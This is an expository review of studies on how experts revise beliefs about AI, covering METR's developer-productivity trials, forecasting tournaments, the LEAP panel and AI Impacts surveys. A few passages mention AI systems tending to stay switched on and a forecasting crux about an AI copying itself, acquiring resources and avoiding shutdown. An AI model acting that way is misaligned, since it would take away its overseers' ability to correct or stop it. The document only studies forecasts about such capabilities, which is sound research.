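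UC Merced's *Smaldino Studies Change in Psychologists' Beliefs in New Study* (2021), a notice about one of the study's co-authors, reports that the psychologists changed their minds in the right direction and had predicted quite accurately how much they would. McDiarmid and colleagues found no sign that psychologists became more critical of a replication when this would have protected their earlier view, or that those personally invested in a finding changed their beliefs less. But the psychologists' beliefs changed less than in the Bayesian model, whether the evidence should have raised or lowered their confidence.

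That shortfall is hard to interpret because the model assumes that people trust the replication. Suppose a psychologist's best guess for an effect is 0.40, with an uncertainty (standard deviation) of 0.20, and a replication reports 0.05 with an uncertainty of 0.03. Bayes' rule averages the two numbers, weighting each by one divided by the square of its uncertainty. The guess gets a weight of 25 and the replication about 1,111, so the new estimate is 0.06. If the psychologist thinks a fault in the procedure could have shifted the replication's result by about 0.20, the replication's weight drops to about 24 and the new estimate is 0.23, about halfway between the original guess and the replication's result.

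A psychologist who moves halfway may be stubborn or may have real doubts about the replication. The psychologists accurately predicted how far they would move, which favours the second explanation at least slightly, because people who become stubborn only after seeing unwelcome results should move less than they predicted. These psychologists seem to have decided beforehand to discount the results, perhaps by too much.

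AI researchers may well do worse than the psychologists at revising their beliefs. The psychologists received a clear number from a large study planned in advance, whereas an AI result often comes from a company announcement that leaves out the number of attempts.

### Rating a study by its conclusion

*The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (Koehler, 1993) gave research reports to 297 advanced graduate students in the sciences, and separately surveyed practising scientists on both sides of the dispute over extrasensory perception. Both groups judged a report to be of higher quality when it agreed with their existing beliefs. The effect was larger for general judgments, such as the overall quality of the method, than for specific ones, such as whether the randomisation was adequate.

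In *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, Masnick and Zimmerman asked 94 participants to state a belief about a study's outcome before reading the report. Those whose belief the study confirmed rated its method more highly and its results as more important and more interesting.

It can be reasonable to trust a study less because it contradicts what one already believes. If a one-kilogram bag of sugar weighs three kilograms on the kitchen scales, it is sensible to conclude that the scales are broken. Suppose a scientist is 90% confident in a claim and thinks there is a 70% chance that a new study of it is sound. A sound study gets the right answer 95% of the time, and an unsound one half the time. By Bayes' rule, the scientist's confidence that the study is sound should rise to 80% if it supports the claim and fall to 40% if it contradicts it. The scientist is therefore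 right to rate the same method differently depending on the result.

However, the scientist's belief in the claim should also fall after the unwelcome result, from 90% to 67%. A scientist can easily count the disagreement twice, by marking the study down to 40% because of its conclusion and then using that 40% to decide how much the conclusion should count. Their belief then falls only to 81%.

Rating a study by its conclusion is therefore rational only under fairly narrow conditions. The reader's earlier belief has to rest on good evidence of its own, and the conclusion should affect only their guesses about things they cannot check. Someone who can see how a study assigned people to groups doesn't need to infer it from the result. The second condition may partly explain why Koehler found a smaller effect for specific judgements. His Bayesian analysis suggested the pattern might be defensible,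 but he argued against scientists adopting a Bayesian approach to such judgements.

By this standard, a sceptic may suspect contamination after a surprisingly high score, and an optimist may suspect bad prompting after a surprising failure, as long as each also revises their belief somewhat. Both can guard against bias by judging the method before they know the result. This is one reason opponents sometimes design a test together, which is called an adversarial collaboration.

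### Short readings for AI experts

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tried to change AI experts' minds. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The 111 who took part rated nine statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", read a short passage and rated the statements again.

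The survey software gave each person one of four passages at random. In one, Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, warned of the danger of machines whose goals differ from ours. Another was an older warning by computer scientist Bill Joy, mainly about other technologies. The third came from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's dramatic account of AI's near future. The fourth, a magazine article on preventing malicious uses of AI, served as a baseline because it did not discuss existential risk.

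Respondents became slightly more worried on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the four passages had similar effects. Field suggests that experts hold stable worldviews, with one group seeing AI as a controllable tool and another seeing future AI as an agent that people may be unable to control.

The experiment is too small to support much of that. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per passage, and their answers to a typical statement varied by more than a point, so the experiment could easily have missed a real shift of a quarter of a point. Field also could not tell whether any change would have lasted.

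The passages also contained arguments and scenarios, but no new result that experts would have had to explain. One respondent complained that the writers "extrapolate naively from a graph". Someone who rejects that extrapolation can accept every data point on the graph and still have no reason to change their mind. Even so, the lack of change is a little surprising, because many respondents presumably had something to learn about the subject. Sixty-three percent had never heard of, or knew only the name of, instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on.

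Field's survey is mainly about risk, and people can change their minds about what AI can do without changing their minds about whether it is dangerous. The survey's closest statement to a claim about what AI can do was that existing machine-learning methods can produce AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists. Before the reading, 27% of respondents agreed. Even a larger version of the survey would not show whether respondents would have changed their answer after seeing an AI system do original science.

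### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested whether programmers who use AI tools every day can tell if the tools help. They ran a randomised trial for METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, with 16 developers of large open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read and improve). The developers had worked on their project for five years on average.

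Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. In all, the developers completed 246 tasks of about two hours each. The researchers also gave outside experts a detailed description of the trial, asked them to predict the result and offered most of them up to $50 for accuracy.

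| Source of the figure | Change in time per task when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecasts before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers' estimates after the trial | 20% less |
| 34 economics experts | 39% less |
| 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

The developers were not bad at estimating in general. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they could tell long tasks from short ones. Their mistake was about the effect of AI, and doing the work hardly corrected it. Their average estimate moved four percentage points towards a measured result that was 43 points from their original forecast. (The comparison is rough, since the first figure averages forecasts for separate tasks and the second is an overall judgement.)

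Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. For instance, the developers already knew their projects very well, and the projects were large and had unwritten conventions that the AI tools did not follow. Developers accepted less than 44% of the code the tools suggested. Inexperience with Cursor was a less convincing explanation, because developers who had used it before slowed down by a similar amount.

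The size of the slowdown is fairly uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. In an article on how it presented the trial, METR (2025) describes the developers' overestimate as a much more robust finding. Even a 2% slowdown is far from the speed-up the developers believed they had experienced. METR considered leading with the overestimate but decided it would be wrong to play down a measured slowdown, partly because its own researchers might be overrating AI.

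The result also contradicted the researchers' expectations. Fortune reported that it surprised Becker and Rush as well as the developers, and METR had recently published research showing rapid progress on software tasks. In *Prior beliefs and the interpretation of scientific results*, Eidels (2023) asks whether a result that refutes a researcher's own theory should carry the same weight as one that supports it. Here the unexpected result probably deserves more weight, since any unconscious bias at METR would more likely have favoured finding a speed-up.

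### What personal experience can establish

Each developer in the trial did a task only once, with or without AI, and never found out how long the same task would have taken the other way. The average developer completed about 15 tasks, which varied a lot in length, so even one who timed them carefully would have struggled to detect a 20% difference. Some also said working with AI took less effort, and easier work may feel faster, although the researchers found only mixed evidence that developers were trading speed for ease.

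In Bayesian terms, the feeling of being faster with AI has a likelihood ratio close to 1 if people have it almost as often when AI slows them down. If 80% of developers feel faster when AI speeds them up, and 70% feel faster when it doesn't, the feeling should raise someone's confidence that AI speeds them up from 50% to only 53%. Having the feeling every day adds little evidence, because the same illusion can recur every day.

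Personal experience is much better evidence for other claims. A programmer who checks an agent's repairs can see that it fixes bugs, and roughly how often, but can't compare this with the work they would otherwise have done. The same applies to sceptics, who may remember an hour wasted on bad AI code without noticing the hours AI saved elsewhere.

People who judge AI by their own experience can also overlook the extra work it creates for others. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding assistants and agents both made coding more productive, but the amount of software that firms produced did not rise as much. With agents, colleagues took longer to review code and asked for revisions more often. A developer who correctly notices that coding goes faster may therefore overestimate how much the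 firm's output has risen.

### METR's follow-up in 2026

METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025 and published the results in February (METR, 2026). The trial covered 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial, and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true gains were probably larger.

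The developers' beliefs about AI had begun to interfere with METR's measurement. Some refused to join the trial because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% told METR that they kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. One developer finished none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. Suppose AI halves the time for 40% of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the others. If the developer keeps all the tasks on which AI helps out of the trial, the trial will show no effect.

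METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did other work while an agent was busy, found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

METR has since considered several other designs. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would stop them from holding back particular tasks, but would probably put off even more of those who rely on AI. Giving everyone the same task avoids the problem of choosing tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on 30 November, describes a pilot of this kind. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains an AI model, and METR randomly gave each of them one of two Anthropic models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those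 with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot measured the advantage of a better model on one task, and nobody had to work without AI.

The 19% slowdown is still a valid measurement of early-2025 tools used by experienced developers on projects they knew well. It is a poor guide to the tools of late 2026, and a sceptic who cites it as one makes the kind of mistake that *Frontier Lag* criticises in papers based on old models. The finding that developers misjudge their own gains is less dated, since it concerns people more than any particular model. But it comes from 16 people, and METR knew of no other study that had compared estimated and measured gains in the same group, so today's programmers may not overestimate by the same 40 percentage points.

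Self-reported gains from AI have risen a lot since then. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. Seven people answered ten times or more to at least two of the questions about value. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

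METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey. METR leans towards the explanation that its staff lowered their estimates because they knew about the 2025 trial. That would be a rare case of one result changing how experts interpret their own experience. But the staff may have corrected too far, or their work may suit AI less well. Nobody had asked them the same questions before the trial, so the survey can't separate these explanations.

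Neither Field nor METR measured experts' credences in a capability claim before and after showing them an AI result. A conference abstract, *How do Researchers Update Their Beliefs?*, describes a suitable design. The study followed 214 scientists contributing to multi-lab replications and asked for their beliefs before they collected data, after they saw their own results, and after they saw the results from all the other labs. Mathematicians could do the same with AI by giving a model unpublished problems from their own work. Their answers at the three stages would show whether a success on their own problem changes their beliefs more than a table of other people's results, and whether it should.

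## Forecasting tournaments and panels that followed experts over time

In a forecasting tournament, people give numerical forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how well people predict, has collected such forecasts from AI experts since 2022 and asked many of them the same questions more than once.

### The persuasion tournament of 2022

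From June to October 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity from AI, nuclear war, disease and climate change. About half were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. Most of the others were specialists in one of the threats. The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, offered $2,000 to $10,000 for at least three hours a week over three or four months. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on it, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

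*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with the institute's research director about the procedure. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and specialists. The organisers next merged the superforecaster teams with the specialist teams, and finally each team read the other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage.

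Participants could win cash prizes for being persuasive, with teammates voting on whose comments and explanations had helped them most. The organisers also set money aside to reward accurate short-term forecasts in 2024 and 2030. Because questions about 2100 would resolve too late to pay participants for accuracy, the organisers rewarded them on long-term questions for predicting what other superforecasters and specialists would say. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, which set out the plan for such tournaments, addressed debates that stall because nobody has a reliable way to weigh the competing claims. Karger's team had some evidence that rewarding people for predicting others' answers works. In an experiment with 1,500 members of the public, those paid for guessing superforecasters' answers were about as accurate as those paid for being right, and both groups were more accurate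 than people with no incentive.

Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The largest disagreement was about AI. The AI specialists' estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, while the superforecasters' estimate fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the specialists' estimate was still about eight times as high. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he would not put much weight even on this convergence, because news about AI safety during those months may have reassured the specialists. About half of the experts also dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, which makes any change in the experts' median harder to interpret.

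Participants had their own explanations. Some blamed the format, because people argued in comment threads and might wait more than a week for a reply. One thought strong team identities had made people stubborn. In *The Extinction Tournament*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most. McCluskey noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise in his part of the tournament, and thought 59 questions had spread the discussion too thinly. Many superforecasters suspected that recent AI progress was a familiar kind of hype, and he could not get them to look closely at why he disagreed.

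McCluskey did have one success, with another participant who thought it a great mystery how an AI system could ever understand causality. McCluskey pointed them to the work of Judea Pearl, who developed a mathematical theory of cause and effect, and the participant began to think the problem might be solvable. McCluskey suspected that the participant had other objections the two never discussed, so the argument may have removed only one of several reasons for doubt.

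Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest a less flattering explanation in their academic paper on the tournament, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. They think the lack of movement is easier to explain if participants were looking for evidence that they were right, on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong, than if they were weighing evidence as Bayes' rule requires. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried others were.

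That may well be part of the explanation, but people can follow Bayes' rule and still disagree after months of debate. The participants mostly exchanged arguments and opinions, and someone who has already rejected an argument learns little from hearing it again. Karger recalls an expert who based a forecast on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord. A superforecaster replied that this was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence at all. If neither side gives the other's opinion much weight, hearing it should not change their forecasts much.

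Much stronger AI systems appeared soon after the tournament, including OpenAI's ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March. When the institute went back to a few of the forecasters in May 2023, most did not want to change their answers, according to Astral Codex Ten. An earlier survey helps to explain why. After the tournament, the institute had asked superforecasters to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do most intellectual work as well as people, would exist by 2070. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI rose only from 0.38% to 1%. If being certain of AGI would raise a forecaster's estimate only to 1%, GPT-4 would hardly raise it further, even if the forecaster had been badly wrong about how fast AI was improving.

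Small changes in such low estimates may also mean very little. The institute put the same questions to members of the public, whose median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was 2%. When the researchers showed them the probabilities of some rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked again, the median fell to one in 30 million. In a later test, some people chose the lowest number on whatever list they saw. Superforecasters are used to working with probabilities and would probably be less affected, but nobody had tested them when Karger spoke to Rodriguez.

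### The forecasts that came due by 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions (counting separate dates and sub-questions) that the institute could check by 2025. Four of the outcomes concerned AI performance: a gold-level score at the mathematical olympiad by 2025, and scores on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The table shows the probability that each group had given to what happened.

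| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters more so. The last column can be used as a likelihood ratio for deciding which group to trust about AI benchmarks. Someone evenly split between them before the olympiad should be 79% in favour of the experts afterwards. Multiplying all four ratios gives about 65, but this greatly overstates the evidence because all four outcomes depended on the same general improvement in language models.

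The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology because they expected faster progress. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide companies would be removing from the air, and the experts' overestimate was about twice as large. The experts had also expected faster progress than the superforecasters on AI, but there it made their forecasts more accurate.

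Across all resolved questions, experts answering within their own field were about as accurate as superforecasters. The typical member of each group did no better than simple rules that extended the current trend or assumed no change. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual forecast, but it still did not beat trend extrapolation. Experts' reasons for expecting a departure from the trend seem to have added little accuracy on many short-term questions.

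The institute also found that the correlations between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their forecasts of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. In 2024 Karger had told Rodriguez and Harris that this might happen, because people who disagreed about the risks had given surprisingly similar short-term forecasts. In Bayesian terms, if two views of the year 2100 give almost the same probabilities for 2025, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 whatever happens in 2025. Karger compared the situation to standing at the start of a curve that could stay flat or rise exponentially. The olympiad result was therefore a good reason to expect faster progress on benchmarks, but it gave little indication of who was right about extinction.

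The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts put it at 9%.

### Searching for a crux

Some readers of the tournament's results thought the participants had not engaged deeply enough to change their minds. By then, the institute had run a smaller project on AI alone, in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this adversarial collaboration between 11 people who were sceptical about the risk from AI and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by people in the effective altruism movement.

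Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31. They read background material, argued online and met on video calls. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) by 2100. The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed this to new political and public attention to AI risk after GPT-4 rather than to the sceptics' arguments. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the remaining gap well.

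The participants also looked for cruxes that would be resolved by 2030. For each candidate, a participant estimated the probability that the event would happen, and the probability of catastrophe if it did and if it did not. The researchers used these estimates to calculate how far the participant expected their forecast to move. In their example of a useful crux, a concerned person puts the probability of catastrophe at 25% and gives some event a 20% chance. Their forecast falls to 6.2% if the event happens and rises to 29.7% if it does not. The weighted average is still 25%, as it has to be for anyone whose forecasts are consistent.

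A good crux for one person does not necessarily bring two people's forecasts closer together. If both give the event the same probability, and the same person would have the higher forecast whatever the answer, the average gap between their forecasts after the answer will equal the current gap. They can expect to converge only if they disagree about how likely the event is.

The best crux for narrowing the gap was whether METR, or a similar group, would find before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, but such a finding would raise their forecast of catastrophe from 0.1% to about 1%. These figures imply that a typical sceptic's forecast would fall only to about 0.09% if there were no such finding. The concerned group would become less worried in that case, because AI would have improved for years without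 showing these abilities.

In an invented example, a concerned person at 25% gives this finding an even chance, and would move to 30% if it happened and 20% if it did not. If the sceptics are right that it almost certainly won't happen, the concerned person will end at about 20% and the gap will shrink by about 5 points. If the even chance is right, the sceptics will rise to only 0.55% on average, and the gap will shrink by less than half a point. Most of the possible convergence in this example would come from years in which nothing alarming happened.

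For the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the crux to narrow the gap only slightly, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. They found no strong cruxes in AI's near-term economic effects or in many of the usual measures of AI progress. This is less surprising given that both groups already expected AI to exceed human performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, the sceptics with 90% confidence and the concerned group with 88%. A new result showing that such AI was possible would have confirmed what they already believed.

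The two groups disagreed much more about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Yet when asked about a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance, not far below the concerned group's 40%.

One of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this was probably because respected peers who change their minds are likely to have learned something new. People may also follow their friends, and the project could not separate the two explanations.

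The researchers tested only one crux at a time. Thirty yes-or-no questions have more than a billion possible combinations of answers, so nobody could give a forecast for each. Several developments together might change someone's forecast a lot, even if each would have a small effect alone. Participants may also have been wrong about how they would react.

A common objection is that the organisers chose people with extreme views. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, one superforecaster argued that an argument is probably weak if careful people study it for many hours and remain unconvinced. Another commenter, who had taken part in the project, replied that the organisers had picked these people because they disagreed. One of the sceptics answered that they could still have raised their forecasts by a few points if the discussion had revealed flaws in their reasoning.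 The superforecaster added that debate had not moved superforecasters much in 2022 either, when the organisers had not picked them for their scepticism.

The objection is right about the size of the gap. The figures of 20% and 0.12% come from 22 people chosen because they disagreed, so they don't show the normal gap between experts and superforecasters. The 2022 tournament ended with a gap of under three percentage points on a similar question. The objection is weaker against the finding that debate changed little, because the larger and more loosely chosen group in 2022 behaved in much the same way. But people with firm and extreme views are probably harder to persuade than most, so the project may understate how much debate would change an ordinary expert's views.

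Another commenter objected to the definition of catastrophe. He thought AI systems could take control of the world and still leave many people alive, and that the definition covered only about a quarter of the disasters he had in mind. The institute replied that it had also asked about the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years. The two groups still disagreed on this broader question, with a median of 32% in the concerned group and 1% among the sceptics.

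### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In mid-2025 the institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people about AI roughly once a month without requiring them to persuade one another. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered the second survey, or wave. The experts were computer scientists, people in industry, economists and staff at policy think tanks.

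One question in that wave asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. The median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that, across all the panel's questions, about half of the variation came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty, so a median of 10% can hide a wide range of views.

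In 2025, forecasters had good reason to give a low number, because mathematicians had solved only one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in 25 years and nothing AI had yet done in mathematics was nearly as difficult. They also had some reason to give a higher number, because models had just reached gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad and the question included proofs that AI had substantially helped to find.

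The experts' forecasts imply a fairly steady rate. If each date means the end of the year, the rate is between 4% and 5% a year up to 2027, about 4% a year from 2028 to 2030 and about 7% a year in the 2030s. Mathematicians working without AI had solved one of these problems in 25 years, or 4% a year, so in the short term the panel expected AI to help solve them at about the same rate. That would have been a sensible starting point for a technology that was not improving quickly.

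In September 2026 OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. This does not prove that a forecaster who gave it a 10% chance was wrong, because events that a perfectly calibrated forecaster puts at 10% happen one time in ten. It does favour a forecaster who had said 50% over one who had said 10%, by a factor of 5.

The panel had already been too low on other questions about AI performance. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, matching the forecast for 2030. A reader pointed out that this was five problems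 out of 15, and that earlier models had between them already solved three. The new score was real progress, but the jump looks larger than the underlying change because there are so few problems.

Something similar happened in spring 2026 with METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best model could complete 1.5-hour tasks with 80% success. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

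### How far the panel moved in nine months

That spring survey, Wave 8, repeated a question from Wave 1, held in the summer of 2025. The question asked what level AI would reach by 2040 on a ten-level scale of technological importance devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is the technology of a decade, such as credit cards, level 8 that of a century, such as electricity, and level 9 that of a millennium, such as agriculture. Panelists gave a probability to each level, and the researchers used these to calculate an average. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers from the two waves.

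| Group | Wave 1 | Wave 8 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one point of their first answer, 15% raised it by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point. AI progressed rapidly in the nine months between the two answers, yet nearly as many people lowered their answer by more than a point as raised it by that much. Because the researchers compared the same people, a change in who answered cannot explain the result.

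The 74% who stayed within a point may have changed their views more than that figure suggests. Most plausible answers lie between levels 7 and 9, so someone could move from 7.5 to 8.4, nearly half of that range, and still count as staying within a point. An average rise of 0.20 would result if every expert moved 10 percentage points of probability from level 7 to level 9. The share of experts who considered level 8 the most likely rose from 38% to 53%.

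The gap between experts and superforecasters also halved, from 0.36 to 0.17, although nobody had paid them to persuade each other. The gap on extinction from AI had roughly halved, in percentage points, during the 2022 tournament, so these figures aren't evidence that new events bring the two groups together better than debate does. The two questions are also very different. Someone can agree that AI will matter as much as electricity without changing their mind about extinction, and a scale that stops at 10 leaves much less room to disagree.

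The comparison cannot show what caused the movement. Many AI results appeared between the two waves, and the panelists first answered at around the time of the olympiad result, so the figures do not isolate even that result's effect. Moreover, the question is about AI's effect on society. An expert might have become much more impressed by AI's mathematics but still expect businesses to adopt it slowly.

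In Wave 8, panelists also estimated the chance that more than half of them would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and when this would happen if it did. The survey defined AGI as a system that outperforms 90% of professionals on nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave this an 80% chance and, if it happened, expected it in 2050. The superforecasters, who had been more sceptical than the experts in 2022, gave the same probability and a median date of 2047.

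Such forecasts depend heavily on the exact wording of the question. In Wave 9, experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models. The order did not count because the question covered only initial releases, and Anthropic had already released both models.

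A short summary can also make forecasters sound more confident than they were. In Wave 5, the institute asked superforecasters when AI would beat them on ForecastBench, a benchmark of forecasting accuracy. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, rejects the word "bullish" for their views and argues that the institute's blog post left out qualifications included in the full report. Good Judgment has a commercial reason to defend human forecasters, but anyone citing a panel as evidence that experts have changed their minds should still check the full question and the spread of answers.

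The questions in Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, dealt more directly with what would change the experts' minds about risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports their forecasts of the chance that, by 2100, a catastrophe related to AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median forecast is 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, and 10% if progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work.

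This can be reconciled with the 2023 project, in which measures of AI progress were weak cruxes. The Wave 9 panelists compared two very different worlds, each the product of many developments, while the 2023 participants considered one question at a time. An expert could expect to become five times as worried after years of rapid progress but hardly more worried after any single result.

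## Surveys and publication records of whole fields

Suppose a research field has 100 members, 20 of whom expect fast progress in AI. If another 100 people join and 80 of them expect it, the share rises from 20% to 50%, even though no original member has changed their mind. Repeatedly surveying the same experts can rule this out, but the largest surveys reach thousands of AI researchers, most of them different people each time.

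### Three rounds of a survey of AI authors

The research group AI Impacts runs the longest series of such surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the 2022 and 2023 rounds and compares them with 2016. The surveys went to researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences. One question was when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another was when machines could do the same for every occupation. The table shows the year by which the combined forecast gave each a 50% chance.

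| Round | Respondents | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The all-tasks date moved by one year over six years that included OpenAI's first GPT language models, then by 13 years over the next 14 months. Although the all-occupations date moved by 48 years in the same 14 months, both changes cut the expected wait by about 35% (from 37 years to 24 for tasks, and from 142 to 93 for occupations).

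Between the last two rounds, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, two widely publicised open letters about AI safety appeared, and governments began to discuss regulation. The surveys cannot separate the effects of these events. It would be slightly odd if ChatGPT were the main cause, because it was a chat version of a type of model that researchers could already use. Well-informed experts should have learned less from it than the public did.

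The share of respondents who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022, while the all-tasks date hardly moved, and then only to 70% in 2023. Respondents' median probability for an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5% in all three rounds.

### Whether the same people moved

These surveys provide almost no evidence of whether individuals changed their minds. Alexander points out in *Through a Glass Darkly* that only 45 of the roughly 740 respondents in 2022 had also answered in 2016. Comparing even those 45 people's answers across the two years would be difficult, because the researchers randomly gave people different questions to keep the survey short.

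The sample also changed in 2023, when Grace and colleagues invited authors from six publication venues instead of two. This probably explains little of the shift, since the opinions of respondents from the original two venues were very similar to those of the full sample. The questions were nearly identical each time. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the group paid respondents and kept the invitation vague to avoid hearing mainly from people with strong views on AI risk. Only 15% of those invited in 2023 took part, but Grace and colleagues found no sign of a bias large enough to change the results much.

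New respondents probably don't account for the whole change in the forecast. If half of the 2023 respondents were new to the field and everyone else still expected machines to outperform humans at all tasks by 2060, the newcomers would have had to expect it by 2034 to bring the average down to 2047. If only a third were new, their date would have had to be 2021, which had already passed. This calculation is rough because it treats the combined forecast as a simple average of people's dates, which it isn't quite. Many people who first appeared on the 2023 invitation list must also have been students or researchers already in 2022. So a good many individuals probably did change their minds in those 14 months, though nobody can tell from the survey who they were, or whether a few moved a long way or many moved a little.

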